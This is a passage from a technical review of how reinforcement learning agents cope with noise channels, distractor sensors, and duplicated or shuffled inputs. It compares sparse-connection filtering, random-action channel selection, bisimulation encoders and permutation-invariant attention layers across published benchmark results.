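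*Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) gives a more general theory of why ordinary networks are slow to ignore inputs. A network with a fully connected input layer and symmetric random starting weights, trained by gradient descent, is rotation invariant, meaning it would learn equally well if the input space were rotated so that every input became a blend of the original ones. It therefore can't exploit the fact that only a few of the original inputs matter. When there are fewer examples $k$ than inputs $d$, the error of such a learner scales with $1 - k/d$, so half as many examples as inputs leaves about half the error. The paper proves that such learners remain at a disadvantage even when examples outnumber inputs, provided the data is noisy.

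A small change to the network avoids the handicap. If each weight $w_i$ is the product of two trainable numbers, $u_iv_i$, then large weights grow quickly and small ones barely change, which favours solutions that use few inputs. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) applies the theory to classification and describes the learner as spreading its effort over many irrelevant directions. Both papers study supervised learning, so applying their results to control is an inference, but a reasonable one because most of the policies below begin with a fully connected layer.

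### Adding up to 99% noise

The "extremely noisy environment" of Grooten and colleagues is a standard simulated robot task with extra channels of random numbers. If the original task has $d_{og}$ readings and a fraction $n_f$ of all the channels is to be noise, the padded observation has

$$d_{ene} = \frac{d_{og}}{1 - n_f}$$

channels, rounded to a whole number. HalfCheetah has 17 readings, so at 99% noise the policy receives $17/0.01 = 1{,}700$ numbers, of which 1,683 are useless. Humanoid has 376 readings and grows to 37,600. In the main experiments each noise channel gives a fresh draw from a standard Gaussian distribution at every step.

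Grooten and colleagues tested two common algorithms, SAC (soft actor-critic) and TD3. Both train an actor network that chooses actions and critic networks that estimate future reward; SAC also rewards some randomness in the actions. Each agent trained for a million steps. On Humanoid, both algorithms failed at 90% noise. TD3 reached a return of 817; for comparison, SAC reaches about 4,500 without noise. Noise did much less harm on the other three robots. At 90% noise, TD3 still scored 9,453 on HalfCheetah, 3,555 on Walker2d and 2,942 on Hopper. At 98%, SAC still averaged 6,124 on HalfCheetah, so the paper's claim that the standard algorithms could not learn a decent policy on these three robots at that level is too strong in that case.

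Their remedy, Automatic Noise Filtering, changes only the connections between the inputs and the first hidden layer:

1. Before training, remove 80% of these connections at random in the actor and the critics. Each input keeps about 51 of its 256 connections.
2. Train as usual for 1,000 steps.
3. Remove the 5% of remaining connections whose weights are closest to zero.
4. Add the same number of new connections in random places, with a starting weight of zero, and clear any record the optimiser holds from an earlier connection in the same place.
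5. Return to step 2.

For HalfCheetah at 90% noise, the actor has 170 inputs and 8,704 input connections, so each round moves about 435 of them. The algorithm has no information about which channels are real. Connections to noise channels receive contradictory updates, so they stay small and are soon removed, while connections to useful readings grow and survive. Connection counts during training confirm this shift toward useful readings. Some of HalfCheetah's 17 real readings also ended with fewer connections than they started with, which suggests that the task doesn't need all of them.

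Filtering raised TD3's return on Humanoid at 90% noise from 817 to 4,968. On HalfCheetah, SAC with filtering scored 11,914 at 90% noise and 10,007 at 99%. Even with filtering, agents struggled on Humanoid at the highest noise levels.

Grooten and colleagues froze the initial random connections to test whether moving the connections matters or whether having fewer of them is enough. On Humanoid at 90% noise, the frozen version of TD3 beat the ordinary network but did clearly worse than the full method, so having fewer connections and moving them both help. The removal rate doesn't have to match the noise level. On HalfCheetah at 99% noise, removing 80% of the connections scored 10,007, while removing 99% scored 8,641.

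Filtering also helped in the shuffling experiment, which used 95% noise and reordered the channels every million steps. Returns fell sharply after each shuffle, and the agents with filtering recovered faster on all four robots.

Other kinds of noise lowered returns more. When the noise had a standard deviation of 16 instead of 1, SAC with filtering did about as well as plain SAC had with ordinary noise. A non-zero average was more damaging. On HalfCheetah at 98% noise, raising the average of the noise from 0 to 4 reduced the return from 9,250 to 637 with filtering, and from 6,124 to −35 without. Subtracting each channel's average from the network's input would remove this problem. Drawing the noise from the distributions of the robot's real readings also lowered returns considerably with or without filtering, although filtering kept a large advantage.

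### Distractors that behave like sensors

Even those realistic values were independent from one step to the next. Real sensors rarely behave like that. A thermometer drifts, and a nearby machine vibrates at a steady frequency. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026) therefore built three types of distractor in *Discovering What You Can Control*. Autonomous distractors are either oscillators or random processes that wander around an average. Mimicking distractors also wander, but they match the scale, variance, frequency content and step-to-step correlation of the robot's real readings. Reward-correlated distractors depend only on time, but they rise and level off during each episode, like the reward of a robot that starts slowly and then performs steadily.

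The tasks come from the dm_control collection, where returns run from 0 to 1,000. The easy setting adds six autonomous distractors. The medium setting adds 50 distractors and the hard setting 100, and more than half of these are mimics. The table gives SAC's return after 300,000 steps, averaged over five runs. "Selected by mutual information" and "selected by random actions" are two ways of choosing channels before training, which the next part explains. The oracle receives only the real readings.

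| Task (real readings) | Distractors | Ratio | All inputs | Selected by mutual information | Selected by random actions | Oracle |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Walker walk (24) | 6 | 0.25 | 857 | 705 | 854 | 785 |
| | 50 | 2.1 | 902 | 129 | 792 | 785 |
| | 100 | 4.2 | 414 | 87 | 842 | 785 |
| Cheetah run (17) | 6 | 0.35 | 508 | 161 | 429 | 472 |
| | 50 | 2.9 | 113 | 38 | 479 | 472 |
| | 100 | 5.9 | 63 | 33 | 436 | 472 |
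| Reacher hard (6) | 6 | 1.0 | 748 | 197 | 939 | 925 |
| | 50 | 8.3 | 12 | 12 | 929 | 925 |
| | 100 | 16.7 | 8 | 13 | 907 | 925 |
| Cart-pole swing-up (5) | 50 | 10.0 | 725 | 78 | 834 | 821 |
| Finger spin (9) | 50 | 5.6 | 365 | 1 | 587 | 775 |
| Hopper hop (15) | 50 | 3.3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Returns varied a lot between runs. On Walker walk, the policy with 50 distractors scored higher than the oracle, which can only be due to chance. But the collapses are far too large to be due to chance.

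Liu and colleagues conclude that the ratio of distractors to real readings predicts failure better than the number of distractors. A finer series of tests supports this for three tasks. Performance collapsed at 100 distractors on Walker walk, 50 on Cheetah run and 24 on Reacher hard. These numbers are far apart, but the ratios are 4.2, 2.9 and 4.0. Once distractors outnumbered real readings, the return relative to the oracle fell roughly as

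$$\frac{R}{R_{\text{oracle}}} \propto \left(\frac{d_{\text{distractor}}}{d_{\text{real}}}\right)^{-1.71}$$

so doubling the ratio divided the return by about three. Liu and colleagues present this as a description of their data, not a law, and the exponent could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.1 and 2.2.

A likely reason is that the first layer of an untrained network adds up all its inputs with random weights. With 50 distractors, and if the inputs have similar scales, real readings supply about a third of the variation in that sum for Walker walk but only a ninth for Reacher hard. Nobody tested this explanation. Task difficulty also matters. Cart-pole swing-up, which was not in the finer series, has 10 distractors per real reading, yet the policy with all inputs reached 88% of the oracle's return. Similarly, in experiments by Grooten and colleagues, 9 distractors per real reading ruined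 TD3's performance on Humanoid but not on HalfCheetah.

### Choosing channels by randomising the actions

One way to remove useless channels before training is to measure the mutual information between each channel and the agent's actions, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The policy then receives only the highest-scoring channels. In the table, this almost always performed worse than keeping every channel, even though Liu and colleagues gave the method the number of channels to keep.

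They give an example of how it can go wrong. Suppose fluctuations $C$ in a power supply disturb a robot's motor command $a$, and also the reading $d$ of a voltmeter that has no bearing on the task. The real reading $s$ responds to the command:

$$a = C + \xi, \qquad s = \beta a + \eta, \qquad d = C + \varepsilon$$

where $\xi$, $\eta$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent errors. Take $\beta = 1$, give $C$ and $\eta$ a standard deviation of 1, and give the other two errors a standard deviation of 0.1. The voltmeter then shares about 2.8 bits of information with the command, and the real reading only 0.5. A method that ranks channels by mutual information picks the voltmeter, although the command has no effect on it. The fluctuation $C$ is a confounder, a hidden common cause of two things that do not affect each other.

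Choosing the commands at random breaks the link. The voltmeter then carries on as before, while the real reading changes. Liu and colleagues turn this into a test called Interventional Boundary Discovery:

1. Run 80 episodes of 200 steps with a simple untrained controller whose actions follow smooth waves, with weak feedback from the readings.
2. Run another 80 episodes from the same distribution of starting states, but draw every action uniformly at random.
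3. For each channel and episode, calculate the average absolute change over 1 step, 5 steps and 10 steps. The longer gaps catch effects that take time to appear.
4. For each channel and gap, use a standard statistical test (Welch's t-test) to compare the 80 averages from the first set of episodes with the 80 from the second.
5. Adjust the results for the number of tests, so that only about 5% of the selected channels should be false discoveries.
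6. Keep the channels that pass, and train the policy on those alone.

The test uses 32,000 steps of experience, about a tenth as much as the training that follows, and takes two to three minutes on one processor core. On average, 95% of the channels it kept were real, and it kept 95% of the real channels. The resulting policies came close to the oracle on every task except Finger spin. The same channels also helped TD3, raising its score on Walker walk with 100 distractors from 142 to 734, compared with 781 for the oracle.

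The distractors in the main experiments had no hidden common cause with the actions, so a separate test used 12 channels that did. Each method's F1 score combines the share of chosen channels that are real with the share of real channels chosen. The score for mutual information fell from 0.92 to 0.40, and the method selected 8.5 of the 12 misleading channels on average. The random-action test stayed at about 0.95. This is direct evidence for the confounder argument, although no policies were trained in this setting. The usual correction for multiple tests was somewhat too lenient here, and 8.7% of selected channels were false. A stricter correction eliminated these errors but missed slightly more real channels.

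Efroni and colleagues' multistep inverse dynamics was a stronger competitor. It selects channels that help predict which action the agent took from the observations before and after it. On Reacher hard with 50 distractors, it selected four of the six real readings and two distractors, and the return was only 28. The main cause was probably the two missing real readings, since a policy with all six real readings and six distractors scored 748. Liu and colleagues instead attribute the low return to the two selected distractors.

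The random-action test depends on several assumptions:

- Someone must be able to override the robot's actions. This is easy in simulation, but random commands could damage a real machine or injure someone nearby.
- The effects of actions must stay the same during the test.
- Each channel must either respond to actions or run entirely on its own. In practice this can be relaxed, because the test reliably found channels in which the agent's actions accounted for only about 5% of the variation.
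- The effect must appear in the step-to-step changes. The standard version missed nearly all channels in which actions changed only the average level. Adding a second test on each episode's average found all of them.

A more basic limitation is that the test identifies the inputs the agent can influence, which may not be the ones the task requires. These experiments were designed so that the two were the same. In driving, the test could discard the position of an oncoming car because the driver's actions don't affect it, but it would keep the engine temperature because they do.

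On Hopper hop, removing distractors made no difference, since the oracle also scored only 6. Liu and colleagues suggest that the agent never discovered how to hop. Comparing all inputs, selected inputs and the oracle is a useful general test because if the oracle fails too, the distractors are not the main problem.

### Learning to discard noise

Selecting channels doesn't help when every channel mixes useful and useless information, as pixels often do. Another approach is to train an encoder, a network that turns each observation into a shorter list of numbers, so that observations differing only in noise produce the same list.

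Bisimulation metrics define what "the same" should mean. The distance between two observations is

$$d(x_1, x_2) = \max_a \Big( |R(x_1,a) - R(x_2,a)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(P(\cdot \mid x_1,a),\, P(\cdot \mid x_2,a)\big) \Big)$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $P$ is the distribution of the next observation, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts the future. $W_d$ is the smallest average distance achievable by pairing up the possible next observations. Two observations are therefore close if every action brings similar rewards now and leads to similar situations later. If two pictures show the same spot on a path but the ducks on the pond are in different places, their distance is zero, because the rewards are equal and the next observations can be paired so that they again differ only in the ducks. An encoder that reproduced these distances would discard all information about the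 ducks.

The exact metric is impractical because it covers every possible action, so practical methods use only the actions the current policy would take, which loses the guarantee. Luo and colleagues describe a case with two equally good actions that give different immediate rewards. If the policy takes one when the ducks are on the left and the other when they are on the right, the distance between the two pictures is no longer zero, even though the policy is optimal.

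To find out how well such methods work, they compared five of them with plain SAC and with DeepMDP, which trains its encoder to predict the reward and its own next encoding. The study covered 370 combinations of task and noise, with about two million steps of training for each run. As well as the return, they measured a denoising factor:

$$\text{DF} = \frac{\text{Neg} - \text{Pos}}{\text{Neg} + \text{Pos}}$$

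Pos is the average distance between the encodings of two observations with the same task state but different noise. Neg is the average distance between the encodings of two random observations. If changing the noise moves the encoding by 1 unit on average, and random pairs are 3 units apart, the factor is 0.5. A perfect encoder scores 1, and a score of 0 means that changing the noise alters the encoding as much as switching to a random observation. The factor also depends on which states the policy visits, so comparing agents with different policies is not quite fair.

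The first set of experiments added between 2 and 128 channels of independent Gaussian noise to 20 tasks. The average effect was mild. Between 2 and 128 noise channels, SAC's return fell from 863 to 854 on Cart-pole swing-up and from 946 to 911 on Walker walk. The effect was larger on harder tasks. On Finger turn hard, in which a robot finger must turn an object to a small target, SAC fell from 690 to 278, while SimSR, the best of the five metric methods on these tasks, rose from 865 to 899.

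A harder version multiplies the real readings and 32 noise channels by a fixed random matrix, so every input mixes all of them. No information is lost, because the inverse matrix would recover the real readings. But if the noise has a standard deviation of 8 and a robot has 17 real readings with a standard deviation of 1, noise makes up about 99% of the variance of a typical input. All seven methods lost a lot of return as the noise increased, although DeepMDP and SimSR lost less than the others. Selecting channels would also fail here, because every channel both responds to the actions and contains noise.

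These results also show a limit of the rotation theory, which predicts that blending the inputs by a pure rotation makes no difference. A random matrix also stretches some directions and shrinks others, and Adam, the optimiser in this study, is not rotation invariant because it adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Either could explain the extra difficulty.

### What makes these encoders work

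Much of SimSR's advantage was not due to its metric. Luo and colleagues added layer normalisation, which rescales each encoding to a standard average and spread, to the other methods and tested them on six tasks with 32 noise channels at a standard deviation of 8. DeepMDP improved from 168 to 926 on Finger turn hard and from 381 to 891 on Quadruped run, which put it level with SimSR. SAC improved on five of the six tasks. This may be because rescaling stops strong noise from inflating the encoding, but the study did not test this.

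A more careful experiment trained a second encoder on data collected by a SAC agent, without letting that encoder affect the agent. Because the agent was the same in every case, differences in the denoising factor came from how the encoder was trained. Training on a bisimulation-style metric alone removed some noise, but training the encoder to predict its own next encoding removed more. Adding the metric to this self-prediction generally did not help further. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) tests a new bisimulation method on unseen background videos and notes that moving backgrounds can hide parts of the robot. The image then no longer shows the full state, so the theoretical guarantee above doesn't apply.

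The image experiments replaced the plain background of 14 tasks, which fills between 93% and nearly 100% of the picture. Averaged over the 14 tasks, SAC's return was 675 with the original background, 654 with grayscale videos and 645 with colour videos. Grayscale video is the usual test for metric methods, but it barely lowered SAC's average return, even though SAC has no special protection against it. Results varied widely between tasks. Under grayscale video, the return on Cheetah run fell from 577 to 360, while a few other tasks improved. Independent random noise in every background pixel reduced the average return most, to 497. Luo and colleagues have no firm explanation for this, and point out that earlier work on Atari games found natural video harder than random noise.

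RAP, another of the five metric methods, did best on most image tasks, but the study kept its published settings, which almost switch off its metric learning. Layer normalisation was important here too, and removing it substantially reduced every method's performance.

The study also tested the trained policies on backgrounds they hadn't seen. SAC's performance fell only slightly with unseen grayscale videos. Unseen colour videos caused larger drops, and every method had trouble with unseen still images. Training in the still-image setting used a single fixed picture, so the policy never saw the background change.

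### Why the results range from mild to severe

Plain SAC appears in both large comparisons, on several of the same tasks, with very different results.

| Task | Liu and colleagues, 50 distractors | Liu and colleagues, 100 | Luo and colleagues, 64 noise channels | Luo and colleagues, 128 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Walker walk | 902 | 414 | 940 | 911 |
| Cheetah run | 113 | 63 | 598 | 577 |
| Reacher hard | 12 | 8 | 904 | 693 |
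| Cart-pole swing-up | 725 | – | 856 | 854 |
| Finger spin | 365 | – | 837 | 657 |
| Hopper hop | 0 | – | 2 | 0 |

The ratio of distractors to real readings can't explain the difference. Performance on Reacher hard collapsed at a ratio of 4 in one study, but the score was still 693 at a ratio of 21 in the other. Normalisation can't explain it either, because SAC had none in this part of the study by Luo and colleagues. Normalisation does help to explain why some methods in that study coped better than others with loud noise.

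Training time is a more likely cause. Luo and colleagues trained for almost seven times as many steps as Liu and colleagues, who suggest that a policy with limited training can give too much weight to channels that merely correlate with progress, and that a large enough network could learn to ignore them. But Liu and colleagues didn't vary the length of training. Their oracle learned most of the tasks in 300,000 steps, so training was too short only when distractors were present.

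The distractors also differed in kind. Independent noise takes a new value at every step, so in 1,000 steps the learner gets 1,000 separate chances to learn that it is useless. With a channel that drifts slowly, it might get only 20 or so, and the channel can rise and fall with the reward by coincidence. Reward-correlated channels are worse still, because they do track progress through the episode. The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Grooten and colleagues showed that noise with realistic values is more harmful than standard Gaussian noise, but their channels did not drift. Liu and colleagues added the mimics and the reward-correlated channels when they went from 6 distractors to 50, so their experiments don't separate the effect of number from the effect of type.

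The two studies also used different network designs, and Luo and colleagues had the agent repeat each action for two to eight steps. None of the three studies trained SAC on 100 Gaussian channels for 300,000 steps, or on the mimicking distractors for two million, with everything else fixed. Either experiment would separate the effect of training time from that of distractor type.

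## Adding, duplicating and shuffling inputs after training

The agents in those experiments had between 300,000 and two million training steps to learn that some channels were useless. A policy given a new channel after training has fixed weights, so it must infer what the channel is during the episode, from the readings alone.

### What a network needs in order to accept new channels

An ordinary network cannot accept an extra input channel after training because it has no weights for it. An engineer could add weights of zero for the new channel. The network would then run, but the channel would not affect its output, even if it carried useful information. The engineer would also have to know which channel was new.

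Training on randomly ordered inputs doesn't solve the problem of shuffling either, unless there are few inputs. Five readings have 120 possible orders, but the 28 readings of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, have about $3 \times 10^{29}$. Tang and Ha call a policy trained this way only "quasi" permutation invariant, because its invariance depends on the network having enough capacity to learn the different orders.

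*Minimal Neural Network Models for Permutation Invariant Agents* (Pedersen and Risi, 2022) sets out two conditions that a network must meet to handle changes in the order and number of its inputs. No trained weight may belong to a particular input position, and the network must combine its inputs into a summary whose size doesn't grow with their number. An average, for example, meets the second condition because it is a single number however many numbers are averaged. Everything after the summary can be an ordinary network.

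### The AttentionNeuron layer

Tang and Ha meet both conditions with a layer called AttentionNeuron, which they place in front of the policy network. It works as follows at each time step:

1. Each channel goes into its own copy of one small network. All the copies have the same weights, but each has its own memory.
2. Each copy receives the channel's current reading $o_i$ and the policy's previous action, and produces a list of numbers called a key, $\mathbf{k}_i$. The key describes how the channel has been behaving.
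3. The layer compares every key with a fixed set of queries $\mathbf{q}_1, \dots, \mathbf{q}_M$. Training sets the queries, and they don't depend on the observation.
4. Each comparison gives a weight. For each query, the layer multiplies every reading by its weight and adds up the results.

The cart-pole version has 16 queries, so its output is always 16 numbers:

$$m_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{q}_j \cdot \mathbf{k}_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right) o_i, \qquad j = 1, \dots, 16$$

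Here $N$ is the number of channels, $d$ is the length of a query, and tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. A final linear layer turns the 16 numbers into the force on the cart. The action is therefore a weighted sum of the raw readings plus a constant, with the weights recalculated at every step.

The keys need memory because a single reading of 0.3 could be a position, a velocity or the sine of an angle. Several consecutive readings narrow this down, but not always enough. On a legged robot, most channels are joint angles and velocities that have the same numerical limits and vary in similar ways. The previous action helps to distinguish them because each joint's readings respond to its own motor. Liu and colleagues' random-action test relies on the same kind of evidence, but here the policy has to gather it while doing its task.

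*Permutation-Invariant Neural Networks for Reinforcement Learning* (Ha and Tang, 2021), a shorter account of the work, describes each channel's network as inferring what its signal means by attending to the other channels. In the equation for the cart-pole version, however, the weight on a reading depends only on that channel's own history and the previous actions, so one channel can influence another's weight only through the actions.

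### Why the order makes no difference

Suppose there are three channels with readings 0.5, −1 and 2, and that for one query their keys give weights of 0.4, 0.3 and −0.1. The output is

$$0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times (-1) + (-0.1) \times 2 = -0.3$$

If someone rewires the sensors so that the third channel comes first, the products appear in a different order but add up to the same total:

$$(-0.1) \times 2 + 0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times (-1) = -0.3$$

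The layer calculates each weight from its channel's key, so the weight moves with the reading. An ordinary network ties its weights to the input slots, so with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and −0.1 in that order, the rewired readings would give $0.4 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 + (-0.1) \times (-1) = 1.05$.

For image tasks, Tang and Ha replace tanh with softmax, which makes the weights for each query positive and scales them to add up to 1. The scaling divides by a sum over all channels, and that sum doesn't depend on their order either.

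### What duplicates and noise do to the sum

Order doesn't affect a sum, but the number of terms does. If every channel in the example appears twice, the tanh layer adds each product twice, and the output is −0.6. The policy network then receives numbers twice as large as those it received in training. Tang and Ha therefore multiplied the layer's output by 0.5 in their tests with ten inputs, noting that they had trained the policy without normalisation layers. For exact duplicates, halving the output restores the original value of −0.3.

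The correction works only if every channel has the same number of copies. If only the first sensor has a duplicate, the output becomes $-0.3 + 0.2 = -0.1$, and no rule based on the number of channels will restore −0.3 for all 16 queries.

Softmax needs no correction when every channel is duplicated, because each copy gets half the original weight. But the same problem arises when only some channels are duplicated. If the three channels have weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, duplicating the first raises its combined weight to 0.67 and lowers the others to 0.17 each.

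Noise channels are different because they take a share of the softmax weight without adding information. The weight is proportional to $e^s$, where $s$ is the score from comparing a key with a query. With five real channels at one score and five noise channels at a score lower by $g$, noise receives a share of

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{g}}$$

of the total weight. This is 12% for a gap of 2 and 0.7% for a gap of 5, which seems negligible. But with 500 noise channels and the same gap of 5, the share rises to 40%.

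Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove a general version of this. If all scores lie within a range $\delta$, then with $n$ items no weight can exceed

$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{\delta/\theta}$$

where $\theta$ is the temperature, a fixed number that divides the scores. Every weight therefore shrinks towards zero as items are added. They also trained a small attention network to pick out the largest item in sets of up to 16. It put nearly all its weight on the right item at those sizes, but the weight spread out as they doubled the size of the set. A lower temperature makes the weights sharper, and they propose adjusting it to suit the input. Setting it to zero would put all the weight on the item with the highest score, but in large sets that is more often the wrong item.

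A tanh layer doesn't have this problem, because adding a channel doesn't change the weights on the old ones. The total error from independent noise channels grows with the square root of their number, as it does in an ordinary network.

### The cart-pole results

Tang and Ha compared the layer with dense (fully connected) networks that had 16 hidden units. They trained one dense network on the five readings and another on ten inputs, the five readings plus an exact copy of each. They trained the AttentionNeuron policy only on the five readings. The table gives the average return over 1,000 episodes and the standard deviation between episodes.

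| Policy | Five readings | Five, shuffled | Ten (each reading twice) | Five readings and five noise channels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dense, trained on five | 593 ± 433 | 38 ± 120 | – | – |
| Dense, trained on ten | – | – | 593 ± 433 | 137 ± 242 |
| AttentionNeuron, trained on five | 472 ± 426 | 471 ± 426 | 471 ± 425 | 461 ± 410 |

The second dense network, which received every reading twice, shows the danger of redundant channels. When noise replaced the duplicates, its return fell from 593 to 137, even though it still had a clean copy of each reading. Presumably it had divided its weights between the copies, as in the two-input example, although the evolution strategy that trained it doesn't have to divide them equally.

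The results for AttentionNeuron are less impressive than they look because two of them follow almost entirely from arithmetic. Shuffling the inputs doesn't change the sum, and duplicating them doubles the sum, which is then halved. The 471 in both columns therefore confirms that the software implements the equations correctly. Only the noise column tests something the policy had to learn.

The noise in that column had a standard deviation of 0.1, which is small compared with $\cos\theta$, which is close to 1 when the pole is upright. Even if the layer gave every noise channel a weight of 0.5, all five together would add an error of only about 0.11 to each output, or 0.06 after halving. A return of 461 is therefore possible whether or not the layer recognises noise. Grooten and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 1, which would make the error ten times as large.

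The correction is also questionable in the noise test, where the five real readings appear only once, so multiplying the output by 0.5 halves the useful signal. The policy evidently coped with this, since the difference between 472 and 461 is well within chance for 1,000 episodes this variable. But dividing by the number of channels is correct only for duplicates, so choosing the right rule requires knowing whether the added channels are duplicates or noise.

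The gap in scores under ordinary conditions, 472 against 593, is too large to be due to chance. Tang and Ha attribute the lower score to the time the layer needs at the start of each episode to identify its inputs. The layer is useful when nobody knows which five of the ten channels are the original readings, but an engineer who does know would do better to send only those five to the dense network.

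Ha and Tang also describe a demonstration in which the policy still balances the pole with 15 shuffled inputs, ten of them pure noise, but they give no score for it.

### Ant and Pong

The Ant robot has eight motors, and its 28 readings are much harder to tell apart than those of the cart-pole. A dense network scored 2,700 with the readings in their usual order and 232 with them shuffled. An AttentionNeuron policy trained by an evolution strategy scored 2,576 with shuffled readings, less than 5% below the dense network's score with ordered readings.

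Tang and Ha also tried a less demanding method, using behavioural cloning to convert the dense network into an order-independent policy. With the same architecture, the clone's returns averaged 2,034, with a standard deviation of 948. Enlarging the layers after AttentionNeuron raised the average to 2,579 and reduced the standard deviation to 457. A policy that must also identify its inputs may need to be larger than the network it copies.

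In the Atari game Pong, the channels are 196 patches of the screen, each 6 by 6 pixels and covering four consecutive frames. The layer turns them into 400 codes arranged in a 20 by 20 grid, which goes to a convolutional network, the usual kind for images. The layer learns to build a grid that the convolutional network can use, even though the patches arrive in random order. The cloned policy reached the maximum score of 21 with a shuffled screen. Patches of 4 by 4 pixels also worked to some extent, but single pixels did not.

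Since the number of patches can vary, Tang and Ha removed some at random during training, which can also prepare a policy for lost sensors. They then tested each policy with different numbers of patches. A policy trained with 80% of the screen missing rarely won with that much missing, but did reasonably well when it received the whole screen. Tang and Ha report that a policy trained with 70% missing roughly matched the built-in opponent at that level, and won every game with all the patches, without further training.

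This is better evidence than the cart-pole tests that a policy can use new channels, because the added patches carried real information and performance rose. However, the policy was well prepared for them because the missing patches varied during training. It had been trained on every part of the screen, though never all at once. A new type of sensor would be a harder test.

### Reshuffling in the middle of an episode

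The argument about order applies to a single time step with the keys already calculated. In cart-pole and Ant, each key also depends on a memory, which stays with the input slot when the channel moves. After a shuffle, a network that has been receiving the cart's position may receive the pole's angular velocity instead. Invariance therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy will keep performing well after its inputs are shuffled during an episode.

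Tang and Ha tested policies by reshuffling their inputs at regular intervals, which the policies had not been trained to handle. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, except in Pong, where they last about 2,500. CarRacing, which they also used to test policies on new backgrounds, is a driving game seen from above.

| Steps between shuffles | Cart-pole | Ant | Pong | CarRacing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
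| 25 | 107 | 2,053 | −20 | 732 |
| 50 | 163 | 2,319 | −20 | 772 |
| 100 | 242 | 2,406 | −10 | 768 |
| 200 | 318 | 2,493 | −2 | 774 |
| 500 | 407 | 2,548 | 18 | 805 |
| No reshuffling | 472 | 2,576 | 21 | 801 |

The cart-pole policy lost a third of its return when its inputs were shuffled every 200 steps, and more than three quarters when they were shuffled every 25 steps. The policy for Ant, a walking robot, lost only a fifth at the 25-step interval. Much of this difference is probably due to how much harm a few wrong actions do in each task. A badly timed push can topple the pole, and the cart then has to swing it up again, whereas the walking robot can recover its stride.

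The Pong result is more puzzling. The policy lost almost every point when its inputs were shuffled every 25 or 50 steps, even though its keys depend only on the four stacked frames, so a shuffle should disturb them for only a few steps. The CarRacing policy handles its patches in a similar way and was barely affected. This may be because missing the ball once loses a point in Pong, while a car can drift for a moment and stay on the road, but nobody has tested this explanation.

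### Averaging in place of attention

Pedersen and Risi built a simpler network that meets the same two conditions. Each channel goes into its own copy of a small recurrent network, which has memory. The copies' outputs are averaged, and the average goes to a second recurrent network that helps choose the action. Duplicating every input leaves the average unchanged, so no correction is necessary. Adding five noise channels to five real ones would still halve the contribution of the real ones, because the sum is divided by ten instead of five.

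They tested duplicated and reordered inputs on three simple tasks. The table shows the average return on one of them, a cart-pole task that starts with the pole upright and has a maximum score of 500. The four original inputs are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity.

| Network | Inputs doubled | Random order, fixed for the episode | New order every 100 steps | New order every 5 steps |
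|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Averaging, with memory | 488 | 485 | 489 | 482 |
| Averaging, without memory | 496 | 496 | 495 | 496 |
| Standard recurrent network | – | 173 | 73 | 23 |

Shuffling the inputs every five steps did almost no harm, in sharp contrast to the swing-up results. But the second row suggests that this task is too easy to reveal much. The network in that row has no memory and its output doesn't depend on input order, so it can use only the set of current values and can't distinguish the position from the angle. If the two swapped values, its action would stay the same. It still scored 496, so a policy can balance this pole without identifying its inputs.

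Memory made training easier. The evolution strategy typically needed hundreds of generations to find a solution when the small networks had memory, but usually failed to find one within 5,000 when they lacked it. Pedersen and Risi expect the difference to be greater on harder tasks. They also suggest that memory and feedback matter more when the channels' ranges of values overlap, as on a legged robot.

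### Variants that learn faster

AttentionNeuron is expensive to train. The cart-pole policy has fewer than a thousand parameters, but needed about 14,000 generations of 4,096 episodes each, or 57 million episodes. Muzaffar, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Sensory Neurons*, try to shorten this by transforming the keys before comparing them with the queries:

$$K' = K^2 + 2K + Q\,|1 + K|$$

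where $K$ contains the keys and $Q$ the queries. The change adds 85 parameters to the 913 of the cart-pole policy. Training converged after 5,000 generations instead of 14,000 on cart-pole, 5,000 instead of 15,000 on Ant, and 9,000 training iterations instead of 90,000 on Pong.

The paper compares scores when the new version had converged. After 5,000 generations on cart-pole, the new version scored 512 and the original 265. These scores measure learning speed, since the original was still far from the 472 it eventually reached in Tang and Ha's work. The paper doesn't repeat the tests with duplicate inputs or noise channels.

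It states that the new layer remains permutation invariant, but the formula leaves this unclear. On cart-pole, $Q$ has 16 rows and $K$ has five, so the product $Q\,|1+K|$ needs a further rule for combining them. The layer is still invariant if the software combines every key with every query separately, but not if it pairs the first channel with the first query, the second with the second and so on, because each channel's position then affects the result. A test with shuffled cart-pole readings would show whether the layer is invariant.

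Adeel and Bilal (2026), in *Scalable Machines with Intrinsic Higher Mental-State Dynamics*, ran that test on a layer with a similar formula, which they derive from a model of brain cells. They used Tang and Ha's code for both versions.

| Training episodes | Original | Original, shuffled | New | New, shuffled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 279 | 279 | 428 | 267 |
| 5,000 | 340 | 339 | 524 | 508 |
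| 10,000 | 340 | 340 | 538 | 536 |

The original layer scores nearly the same with and without shuffling, as the theory requires. The new layer scores higher after longer training, but after 1,000 training episodes, shuffling reduced its return by more than a third. A fully invariant policy shouldn't show such a gap unless the test used few episodes. This layer may only learn to be nearly invariant as training proceeds.

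Adeel and Bilal also placed a noise channel at each end of the cart-pole's five readings and plotted the attention weights. The original layer gave the noise substantial weight, while the new one gave it almost none. These plots are the most direct evidence on whether the original layer filters out noise, and they suggest it does so poorly. However, they were made after only 100 training episodes, when neither policy had learned much, so the original layer may do better once fully trained.

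### Telling the policy what each channel is

All these policies have to infer what each channel is from its behaviour. In many machines, an engineer knows where each sensor is and can give the policy that information along with the reading, which makes the inference unnecessary.

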